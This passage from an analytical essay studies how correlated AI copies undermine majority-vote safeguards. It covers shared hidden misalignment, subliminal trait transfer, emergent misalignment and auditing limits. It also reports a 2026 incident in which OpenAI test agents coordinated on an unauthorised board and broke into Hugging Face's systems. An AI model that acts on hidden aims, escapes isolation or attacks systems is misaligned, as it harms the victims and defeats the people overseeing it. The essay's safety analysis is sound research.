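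To separate the effect of the questions from the effect of discussion, Bertalanič and Fortuna also calculated the correlation that remained after adjusting for each question's difficulty. On MMLU-Hard, it was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 when copies saw only their own answers and 0.04 when they saw irrelevant ones. The 0.04 figure understates the correlation between copies because of how difficulty was measured. They used the share of copies that answered correctly in the first round, so a question counted as hard if this model usually got it wrong. Adjusting for difficulty therefore removes most of what the shared weights contribute, including the model's consistent errors.

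Debate made the copies agree more often. On MMLU-Hard, 80% of the teams of 30 were unanimous after debate, compared with 69% after self-review, in which each copy saw only its own answer. Teams were unanimous and wrong on 30% of questions after debate and 24% after self-review. On GPQA, they were unanimous and wrong on 48% and 35%, respectively. Accuracy was about the same after debate as after self-review. Some of the agreement after debate came from copies adopting one another's answers, so the Bovens–Beisbart measure of a copy's influence would include more than the direct effect of its own vote.

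How alike copies vote also depends on how many answers are possible. On GSM-Hard, a set of 1,017 arithmetic problems with free numerical answers, Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured the effective number of agents by how varied the answers were. By this measure, 30 copies that reviewed only their own work counted as 6.1 agents, compared with 1.8 after debate. But the larger figure came mainly from wrong copies giving many different numbers. The correlation between the 30 copies in being right or wrong was 0.69, which gives an effective number of 1.4. A Yes-or-No ballot has only one wrong answer, so all the mistaken copies vote the same way.

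Copies of larger models may be even more alike. After debate on MMLU-Hard, the fitted limit on the variety of answers was about 1.04 agents for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.18 for the 7B version.

### Altered versions of one model

Nobody appears to have directly compared how fine-tunes of one base model vote, but some related measurements suggest that a common origin remains detectable after further training. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the pieces of text that different models predict are most likely to come next. In every lineage with more than one model, members resembled each other more than they resembled outsiders. A pair from the same lineage was more similar than a pair from different lineages about 86% of the time. However, two models can make similar predictions about text and still vote differently.

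*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if both had guessed at random among the three wrong options. For Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, the figure was 97%, which fits with the second model being an extension of the first that also processes images.

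Outsiders can't always tell that two models share an origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A designer who gave each model a vote because they came from different companies would have gained almost no variety.

Qi and colleagues compared the actual Yes-or-No choices of two versions of Llama that were altered without fine-tuning. One received a longer prompt that separated reasoning about the individual from considerations about the voter's community. For the other, they used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations as it produces each answer. The two versions made the same choice for 91.3% of respondents in the 2020 sample.

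That is almost the same agreement as for the unrelated committee members in the table of 400 proposals, but here it reflects a close connection. Qi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected from each voter's overall leaning, and it equals the correlation if both voters say Yes equally often. These two versions nearly did, so their correlation was about 0.8.

The longer prompt changed the predicted votes of 338 respondents and the steering changed those of 367, with 133 changing under both. Only about 24 would overlap if the two sets were unrelated, so some predicted votes were evidently easier to change than others. The steering, a single change to what the copies share, left 93% of the votes as they were but moved 315 of the 367 that changed towards the Democratic candidate. If fine-tuning works in a similar way, two fine-tuned models could have a high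 average correlation and still differ systematically on a particular subject.

### Models from different developers

Models with no known connection are also far from independent. Besides the HELM records, Kim and colleagues analysed 349 open-weight models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Random guessing would produce 13%, because most questions had ten options.

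Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate what makes two models alike. On the Hugging Face questions, the rate of identical errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for models with the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture, or network design, which may have been trained separately. On HELM, a common developer added only 2.2 points, whereas the rate was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The most capable models thus tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

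Newer models show the same pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models from 12 developers on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. They report that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking among the three wrong options at random would agree far less often, one-third of the time. If the 87% instead refers to the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, chance alone would give two-thirds when two models fail, so the excess would be smaller.

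A better indication of correlation is how often all the models were right or wrong together. All 15 were right on 95 questions. If their errors had been independent, with each model's accuracy unchanged, all 15 would have been right on only about three. All 15 were wrong on five questions, which would practically never happen with independent errors.

Taking the most popular answer among the 15 models gave an accuracy of 0.843. This was above the models' average of 0.746 and better than 11 of the 15, but below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Majority voting therefore improved on a typical model, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help. Correlation between the models kept the improvement small. A majority of 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions,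 but that answer was not always the most popular.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. The groups followed ability more than developer, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues found that a common developer does matter, but they measured agreement differently. Manrique and colleagues counted all agreement, including agreement on correct answers. Models with accuracies of 0.905 and 0.869 must both be right, and so agree, on at least 77% of questions. For the two weakest models, that minimum is 16%. Strong models would therefore look similar on this measure even if their errors were unrelated. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong. Their stronger evidence suggests that both ability and a common developer make models alike.

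Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. After a debate among 30 agents on MMLU-Hard, similarity was 0.879 between two agents of the same family and 0.834 between two of different families. The measure barely corrects for chance, and random guessers would score 0.22, so these numbers are closer to agreement than to correlation. Based on the variety of answers, the mixed team had an effective size of 1.34 agents, compared with 1.12 for a team of copies. Because the agents had already read one another's answers, the comparison may understate how much the families differed at the start.

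### Correlated errors and correlated votes

Even a true correlation between errors is not the correlation between votes. On a Yes-or-No ballot with a right answer, voters who usually find it will usually vote together, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose Yes and No are right equally often and two voters are each right with probability a, whichever answer is correct. If the correlation between their errors is ρₑ, the correlation between their votes is

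ρ = (2a − 1)² + 4a(1 − a)ρₑ

For two voters who are each right 90% of the time and err independently, this gives a vote correlation, ρ, of 0.64. For two who are each right 75% of the time and whose errors have a correlation, ρₑ, of 0.5, it gives 0.625. These values are almost the same, but a majority vote would correct far more mistakes among voters like the first pair. The power formulas use ρ, but predicting whether a majority will correct individual mistakes requires ρₑ.

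Kim and colleagues' main figures show how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. In a vote with only two options, the first rate is always 100%, because two wrong voters must choose the same option.

Some measures of error overstate how alike the voters are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, which the paper calls striking given that three different companies built the models.

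But every forecaster's error includes the same outcome, which alone makes the errors correlated. Suppose half the events happen and two forecasters each independently pick a probability from 0 to 1 at random. The outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to both errors, and each forecast adds 1/12 of its own. The correlation is therefore (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, about the same as between the real models. The error correlations therefore don't establish that the three models make similar judgments, though they may well do so. Some models may also have been trained on the outcomes, which would make their forecasts agree for a reason that wouldn't apply to new proposals.

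In a hiring experiment, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés for each of 30 jobs. They then imagined companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. When 20 companies each used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the companies had chosen independently at random. This shows that 20 models can often reject the same applicant unanimously, but not that they were wrong to do so, since some applicants may have been unsuitable.

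### Random variation and firm dispositions

Copies of Llama sometimes disagreed about a respondent because the model had no strong preference between the candidates. Their disagreement is weak evidence of how they would vote when the model does have a strong preference. Qi and colleagues gave Claude prompts that stated only a person's race, only their gender or only their education. For each group, Claude named the same candidate in all 20 repetitions, even though the temperature was still 0.7 and the order of the candidates alternated.

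A copy could still answer differently after giving 20 identical answers. If the chance of the other answer were as high as 14%, 20 identical answers in a row would still occur about one time in 20. Even at that rate, a committee of nine copies would vote the usual way 99.6% of the time. A short series of repetitions is therefore enough to predict the committee's decision on that question, but it provides almost no information about a different question.

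Raising the temperature has the most effect when the model is already undecided. If a copy chooses between Yes and No in a single random draw, doubling the temperature replaces the odds with their square root. A model that votes Yes with probability 0.6 at a temperature of 1 would do so with probability 0.55 at a temperature of 2. A probability of 0.999 would fall only to 0.97, and a majority of nine copies would still almost certainly vote Yes. The rule is only approximate for models that reason at length before voting, because they make many draws.

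An auditor can find plenty of disagreement on routine proposals and still know little about how copies vote on the proposals that matter most. Suppose a model is equally likely to vote Yes or No on 950 of 1,000 proposals and votes Yes with probability 0.999 on the other 50. Two copies agree on about 52% of the 1,000, close to the 50% expected by chance. But nine copies vote unanimously about 99% of the time on each of those 50. To find them, the auditor has to put each proposal to the copies repeatedly and compare their answers on it. If a hidden aim affects only a few kinds of proposal, the test must also include those kinds.

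## Majority votes among copies with a shared hidden misalignment

A committee of AI voters can look safer than a single AI system. If one voter has an aim that its overseers have not discovered, and votes for a harmful proposal because of it, the others can outvote it. This argument assumes that each voter rarely fails in this way and that the voters fail independently. A majority should then almost never fail, because several rare failures would have to coincide.

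### The arithmetic of safety by majority

If each of three voters fails with probability q, independently of the others, at least two of them fail with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³

If each voter fails independently with probability q = 0.01, a majority of three fails with probability 0.0003, a majority of five with probability 0.00001, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million ballots. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority decisions. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a preprint on combining unreliable problem-solvers, shows that if each of n independent voters is right with probability p > 1/2, the majority errs with probability at most e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²), which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

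The first premise can be true in two ways. In the first, the model definitely has a bad aim, but only 1% of proposals trigger it. In the second, there is a 1% chance that training left the model with a bad aim, which then affects its vote on every proposal. Over 100 ballots, the expected number of failures per copy is one in both cases, but the chance of at least one failure is 63% in the first and 1% in the second. The second premise is doubtful in both cases, because all the copies vote on the same proposal with the same weights.

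If every copy fails on the same ballots, the majority fails on 1% of ballots, however many copies there are. In an intermediate case, a tenth of each copy's risk comes from a cause that makes all copies fail together, and the rest comes from separate causes. All copies then fail together on 0.1% of ballots, which majority voting cannot prevent. Each copy also fails separately on about 0.9% of ballots, but these failures rarely coincide.

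| Copies | All risk separate | A tenth of the risk shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.00000001 | 0.0010 | 0.01 |

In the third column, the correlation between two copies' failures is 0.1, which makes a majority vote of five copies a hundred times more likely to fail than if the copies were independent. Increasing the number of copies from five to nine reduces the chance of failure by almost nothing.

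The effective number of voters understates the risk that a majority will fail. Nine copies whose failures have a correlation of 0.1 count as about five independent voters. A majority of five independent voters would fail with probability 0.00001, but a majority of the nine copies fails with probability 0.001.

### The floor under a shared cause

The general result uses the common-probability model again. On each ballot, let F be the probability that any one copy fails, given everything the copies share, including weights, documents and the content of the proposal. F may be close to 0 on most ballots and much higher on a few. The average of F across ballots is the failure rate of a single copy.

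Aksu's theorem is that, as the number of copies grows, the probability that the majority fails approaches the probability that F is greater than 1/2. Once F is fixed, the copies fail independently, so the share that fails approaches F. With 1,001 copies, that share has a standard deviation of about 0.015 when F is 0.6 or 0.4, so it almost never drops below one half in the first case or rises above it in the second. The majority of a large group therefore nearly always fails on ballots where F is above 1/2 and hardly ever on ballots where F is below 1/2. The theorem excludes ballots where F is exactly 1/2, on which the majority of an odd number of copies would fail half the time.

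It follows that not every shared cause creates a floor. The following cases all have a failure rate of 0.01 for a single copy:

| How the copies fail | Correlation of failures | Majority of 9 fails | Majority of 101 fails | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together, on 1 ballot in 100 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Each with probability 0.6, on 1 ballot in 60 | 0.60 | 0.0122 | 0.0163 | 0.0167 |
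| Each with probability 0.4, on 1 ballot in 40 | 0.39 | 0.0067 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| All together on 1 ballot in 1,000, otherwise separately | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

When each copy fails with probability 0.6 on the dangerous ballots, a majority is less safe than a single copy, because voting makes a likely failure almost certain. When the probability is 0.4, the failures are strongly correlated, but a large enough committee still outvotes the copies that fail. The last case has the weakest correlation, yet its failure rate has a floor that adding copies cannot remove. The correlation between failures therefore does not determine how well a majority protects against them.

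Aksu also considers a model in which a hidden, normally distributed factor affects every voter's tendency to err. Aksu correctly states that the floor is then positive however weak the factor is, but it may be too small to matter. If each voter fails 1% of the time, the floor is about 1 in 2,000 when the shared factor accounts for half the variance in the tendency to err, and about 1 in 10 trillion when it accounts for a tenth.

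How consistently the copies act on a hidden misalignment determines which of these cases applies. A majority can correct occasional lapses. But if a settled aim makes nearly every copy vote the same way on certain proposals, F is close to 1 on those proposals, and the floor is the share of ballots on which they come up.

### When the copies are a minority

If misaligned copies hold fewer than half the seats, they need votes from others to win. Suppose a harmful proposal comes before the nine-seat committee and all the copies vote for it. The outsiders are not misaligned, but each independently misjudges the proposal with probability 0.1. Two copies win if at least three of the seven outsiders make a mistake, which has probability 0.026. Three copies need at least two mistakes among six outsiders, and four copies need at least one among five. The table also gives results for outsiders who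 judge more or less accurately.

| Misaligned copies | Outsiders who must err | Harm passes, outsiders 99% accurate | Outsiders 90% accurate | Outsiders 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 0.00000001 | 0.0009 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.0000007 | 0.005 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 0.00003 | 0.026 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 0.0015 | 0.114 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.049 | 0.410 | 0.832 |
| 5 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

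The probability of harm grows quickly because each additional copy means one fewer outsider has to err. If outsiders are 90% accurate, three particular outsiders all err with probability 0.001, two with probability 0.01, and one with probability 0.1, so the probability rises tenfold with each mistake no longer needed. This increase is partly offset because there are fewer groups of outsiders who could make the mistakes, with 35 groups of three among seven outsiders, 15 pairs among six, and five single outsiders. Overall, the third copy makes harm about 4.4 times as likely, and the fourth about 3.6 times as likely.

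Replacing an outsider with a copy changes the outcome only if the outsider would have voted against the proposal, which has probability 0.9, and the other eight votes split evenly. When two of those eight votes come from copies, an even split requires exactly two mistakes among the other six, which has probability 0.098. The third copy therefore adds 0.9 × 0.098, or 0.089, to the chance of harm. The first copy's seat is decisive in only 0.5% of such ballots, and the fifth copy's in 66%. Each copy up to the fifth adds more than the one before, whereas under random voting each added less to the model's power. The first copy adds little here because accurate outsiders nearly always outvote it.

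These figures apply to ballots on which the copies vote for harm. If their aim affects 1% of proposals, three copies pass a harmful proposal on about 0.11% of all ballots, and five copies on 1%. Limiting the copies to three seats removes most of the risk they pose, provided the outsiders judge independently.

If the outsiders instead all make mistakes on the same 10% of proposals, the harmful option passes with probability 0.1 for any number of copies from zero to four. When their mistakes are independent, the probability is 0.026 with two copies and 0.41 with four. Capable models from different developers often choose the same wrong answers, so the probabilities for independent outsiders are probably too low when the bloc is small.

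### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers tested the assumption of independent failure long before anyone considered committees of language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. If the versions fail independently, the chance that all N fail together is roughly one version's failure rate raised to the power N. Engineers applied this reasoning to the Airbus A310, which used two separately written programs to control its wing slats and flaps.

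For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs without discussing them with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

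The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 of the million tests, when independent failures would be expected to produce less than one such test. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

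Majority voting still helped. From the counts that Knight and Leveson published, one can calculate how often at least two programs in a randomly chosen group of three would fail together:

| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| Two or more of three, if failures were independent | 1 |
| Two or more of three, as observed | 37 |

A vote among three programs would have reduced failures about nineteenfold, not several hundredfold. A vote among all 27 would never have failed, because no more than eight programs failed any one test. In terms of Aksu's theorem, some tests were hard for many programmers, but none was so hard that most got it wrong. A vote among 27 copies of one faulty program would have failed on every test that exposed the fault.

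About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong with limited computer precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Shared faults occurred across both universities, so a common teacher or classroom does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove unique mistakes more readily than common ones.

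Knight and Leveson caution that the result applies to one small application and does not show that N-version programming is useless. Some of its proponents disputed the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one specification. If the same model writes every version, the versions have even more in common than those written by the 27 students.

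### Traits that pass between related models

Fine-tuned versions of a model are less likely than exact copies to share a trait. Fine-tuning may weaken a trait that came from the base model, and a trait that one version acquires during fine-tuning may not appear in the others.

Training data is one way a hidden misalignment could reach the copies. Developers often train one model on another's output, and in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits the data do not mention, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. The experimenters remove everything but the numbers from its output and train a "student" model on them. The student sometimes names cats when asked about its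 favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but not between models with different random starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary because, without one, the same small shifts in the numbers do not correspond to the same preference in both models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this with small open models from the Pythia series, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. They counted a success when a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student, all of which were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

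| What teacher and student had in common | Runs that succeeded | Median increase in preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last two rates were well above chance, so a common origin is not necessary, but far more of the preference passed across with one. That advantage disappeared in a second set of experiments, where students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next piece of text. A teacher built on a different model then often passed on as much of the preference as one built on the student's own base model, or more.

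In those experiments the teachers acquired their preference from synthetic documents, a technique that Marks and colleagues had also used in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Moving the statements of the preference from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher about equally biased but substantially reduced how much of the preference the student acquired. An auditor who measures how strongly one model shows a trait therefore cannot tell how much of it a related model has picked up. Tang and colleagues conclude that auditors also have to examine the training data.

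Nearly all this evidence concerns preferences for animals, in models far smaller than those an organisation would put on a committee. Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA), but not when they trained all the model's weights. Tang and colleagues observed it with full training, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. A common base model is a reason to expect shared traits, but the size of the risk for a fine-tuned model on a real committee is unknown.

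### Context can separate copies

Nief and colleagues also give the best evidence that copies with identical weights can behave differently. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, under a standing instruction that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. After training, 97.9% of its answers about its preferences mentioned wolves under the same instruction, compared with 13.0% under no instruction and 0.9% under Qwen's usual instruction. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

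Five copies of this model with the ChatGPT instruction would almost always share the preference. If the designer gave each copy a different role, perhaps only one or two would show it, and the others could outvote them. This supports the argument for safety by majority, but a designer who doesn't know the hidden trait can't know which instructions bring it out, and different instructions might all do so. Tests of the model should also use the instructions its copies will have on the committee, because the same weights can appear free of a trait under other instructions.

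### Misalignment from narrow training

Training can produce misalignment that nobody intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and in some of them said it wanted to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards as interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Neither rate is enough to predict how a committee of copies would vote. If each copy had an independent 20% chance of giving a misaligned answer to every question, a majority of nine copies would give a misaligned answer only 2% of the time. If the model always gave misaligned answers to a fifth of the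 questions and never to the rest, the majority would give them 20% of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, so the majority's rate is probably between these extremes.

Later work shows that two models fine-tuned from the same base on the same examples can differ in whether they show measurable misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models they trained on insecure code developed it consistently. Three others developed it in one training run but not in a second that differed only in its random seed.

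The amount of training also affects whether misalignment appears. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 steps, but misalignment became detectable only later. Stopping early preserved at least 90% of the learning in five of the seven runs that would otherwise have ended in misalignment. However, it may not remove the disposition entirely. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, an early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

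Models from the same family may not share a misalignment. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), earlier work on the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families found emergent misalignment after training on insecure code only in the variants specialised for programming. Fine-tuned models may also be misaligned in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight open models, trained on thirteen datasets, for eight kinds of bad behaviour and finds that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can have entirely different problems.

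Such differences would make a majority vote more useful. If three fine-tunes each fail on 1% of proposals, their majority never fails when no two fail on the same proposal, but it fails on 1% when all three fail on the same ones. These studies make both outcomes plausible for fine-tunes, depending on the later training and on whether the unwanted trait came from the base model or arose afterwards. There is much less reason to expect copies that receive the same instructions and documents to fail on different proposals.

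### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Many instances of one model may join in the same harmful act outside a laboratory experiment, as an incident in July 2026 shows. While OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, a large group of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the records in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model and the rest on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

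OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of these (58%) took part in the attack. That percentage understates how readily they joined, because many of the others were not running during the attack. METR found that over 90% joined among the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. A commenter on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes a passage about an agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

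Neither percentage estimates how often separate copies would vote for the same harmful proposal. The agents were not voting, and each could act without waiting for a majority. They also read one another's requests, so some may have joined because others already had. An observer cannot tell how much of the agreement came from shared weights and how much from agents following one another. The 1,200 were also a small and unusual part of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, since they were the ones that had found the board.

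The case is still evidence that instances of one model don't always act alike. It also shows that having only partial agreement among copies can be a weak safeguard. If each of nine copies independently had a 90% chance of supporting a harmful proposal, at least one would dissent in 61% of votes, but a majority would still pass the proposal in 99.9% of them. If each copy's chance of support were 58%, the proposal would pass in about 70% of votes.

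### What voting records can reveal

An auditor who wants to know whether copies fail together can start by looking for joint failures in their past votes. Knight and Leveson could show that their programs' failures weren't independent without a theory of what caused them. This approach is difficult to use when the record contains no failures.

Suppose an auditor puts 1,000 test proposals to five copies and all 5,000 votes are correct. If the votes were independent tests, the auditor could be 95% confident that a copy fails on fewer than 0.06% of proposals. But if the copies all fail on the same proposals, the extra four votes on each proposal add no information, and the auditor can be 95% confident only that such proposals make up less than 0.3% of the total. A majority of five independent copies that each failed 0.06% of the time would fail about twice in a billion ballots, while a majority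 of copies that share a fault could fail on up to 0.3% of ballots, more than a million times as often.

Extra copies make a hidden trait easier to detect if it affects their votes only some of the time. Suppose each copy independently votes wrongly with probability f on proposals that trigger the trait. The probability that at least one wrong vote reveals the trait on such a proposal is f with one copy and 1 − (1 − f)⁵ with five.

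| Chance that a copy acts on the trait, f | Trait visible in one copy | Trait visible in at least one of five | Single-copy tests that 1,000 proposals put to five copies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 4,100 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1,650 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1,110 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Repetition therefore helps most with traits that copies seldom act on, and a majority would usually outvote those anyway. For traits that can win a majority vote, putting 1,000 proposals to five copies is much closer to running 1,000 tests than 5,000. The auditor learns more by adding new kinds of proposal than by adding copies.

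A committee whose majority fails more often can also be more likely to show no failures in testing. Suppose each copy in one committee of five fails independently on one proposal in 10,000, while all five copies in a second committee fail together on one proposal in 10,000. Over 1,000 test proposals, the chance that no copy fails is 61% for the first committee and 90% for the second, because the second committee's failures are concentrated on fewer proposals. The majority fails on about one proposal in 100 billion in the first committee and on one in 10,000 in the second.

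Agreement among copies on ordinary proposals reveals little about how they would vote on the rare ones where a hidden aim would matter. Knight and Leveson's experiment illustrates the problem on a small scale. Each program had to pass 200 tests, yet the least reliable one failed on about 1% of inputs. A program with that failure rate has a 14% chance of passing all 200 tests.

An auditor can compare the copies' votes with the outsiders' votes on a mixed committee, but not on a committee made up entirely of copies. If four misaligned copies face five outsiders who are each 90% accurate, about 80% of the harmful proposals that pass do so by five votes to four, with all four copies and one outsider in favour. The auditor can look for ballots on which the copies overruled most of the outsiders, and check whether those ballots concern the same subject. Such a pattern suggests that the copies share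 something the outsiders lack, but it doesn't show who was right, so someone still has to judge the proposals on their merits.

Testing for independence directly takes far more data than most committees could produce. If two copies each fail on one proposal in 10,000, and their failures are independent, they fail together on one in 100 million. To be 95% confident that joint failures are that rare, an auditor would need about 300 million test proposals without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about aircraft software and other programs on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that at the very low failure rates such systems require, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for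 engineers to take it for granted.

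## How much weight a group of copies should have

A designer who cannot test whether copies fail independently can still decide how much weight to give their votes. The right weight depends on the purpose of the vote. On a committee that checks software changes, a vote is evidence about whether a change is safe, and nine copies that always agree provide no more evidence than one. In a council whose delegates speak for people, a vote represents those people's interests, and nine people who want the same thing together have more at stake than one person.

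When members vote independently, the two aims lead to nearly the same weight. Suppose nine people send one delegate, who votes as most of them wish. If each is independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 73% of the time. When Yes and No are equally likely to be right, the most accurate way to combine independent votes is to weight each by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. This gives the delegate 2.5 times the weight of one member. If the nine instead vote for what they want, and each is independently as likely to want Yes as No, the majority outnumbers the minority by 2.46 on average, so the delegate represents a net 2.46 people.

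If the nine always agree, the delegate's weight as evidence falls to one member's vote, while its weight as representation rises to nine votes.

### Kirsch's fair weights

The second weight comes from a theorem in Kirsch (2007), *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*. The theorem concerns a federation in which each state sends a delegate to a council, and the delegate casts all the state's votes for whichever side has a majority in that state. Let P be the lead Yes would have in a popular vote of the whole federation, and C its lead in the council. Kirsch calls the council's weights fair if they minimize the average of (P − C)².

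He makes two assumptions. Every pattern of votes is as likely as its exact reverse, and voters in different states are independent of one another. Voters in the same state may be correlated in any way. Under these assumptions, the states' errors do not interact on average, so one can choose each state's weight separately. If S is the lead in a state and w is its weight, the state contributes the average of

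(|S| − w)² = S² − 2w|S| + w²

to the total error. This is smallest when w equals the average of |S|, the state's expected margin. The delegate acts for the people in the majority and against those in the minority, so the margin is the net number of people the delegate represents.

Grimmett's result on winning margins implies that the weight of a group of interchangeable members is its size multiplied by one member's conditional influence. For copies that always agree, the weight is the number of copies. The table compares these copies with independent members and with members who share a probability of voting Yes that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

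| Members | Weight if independent | Weight with a shared probability | Weight if they always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.46 | 5 | 9 |
| 101 | 8.04 | 51 | 101 |
| 10,001 | 79.8 | 5,001 | 10,001 |

For independent members, the weight grows with the square root of the group's size, as in Penrose's square-root law for councils. In the other two columns, the weight grows in proportion to size, although the effective number of voters among 101 members falls from 101 for independent members to 2.94 in the second column and 1 in the third.

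Kirsch's collective-bias model is the common-probability model with the shared probability of voting Yes written as (1 + Z)/2, where Z measures the bias on a scale from −1 to 1. The expected margin of N members differs from N times the average size of Z by at most √N. A fair weight is therefore roughly proportional to N, unless the bias is very weak. If the bias weakens in larger groups as N^(−α), with α below 1/2, the weight grows as N^(1 − α). The value of α from American presidential elections, 0.16, would give N^0.84, so a state with 100 times as many voters would have 48 times the weight, compared with ten times under the square-root law.

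In Kirsch's second model, the voters influence one another. He borrows it from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. The probability of a pattern of votes with lead S is proportional to

e^(βS² / (2N))

β measures how strongly voters prefer to agree, and β = 0 makes them independent. Suppose the other voters lean 60% to 40% towards Yes. If β is 0.5, a voter says Yes with probability 0.55, which is a weaker lean than the others have, so a chance lead tends to die out. If β is 1.5, the probability is 0.65, which is a stronger lean, and the lead grows until about 93% of the group is on one side.

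The change happens at β = 1. Below that value, the expected margin is approximately

√(2N / (π(1 − β)))

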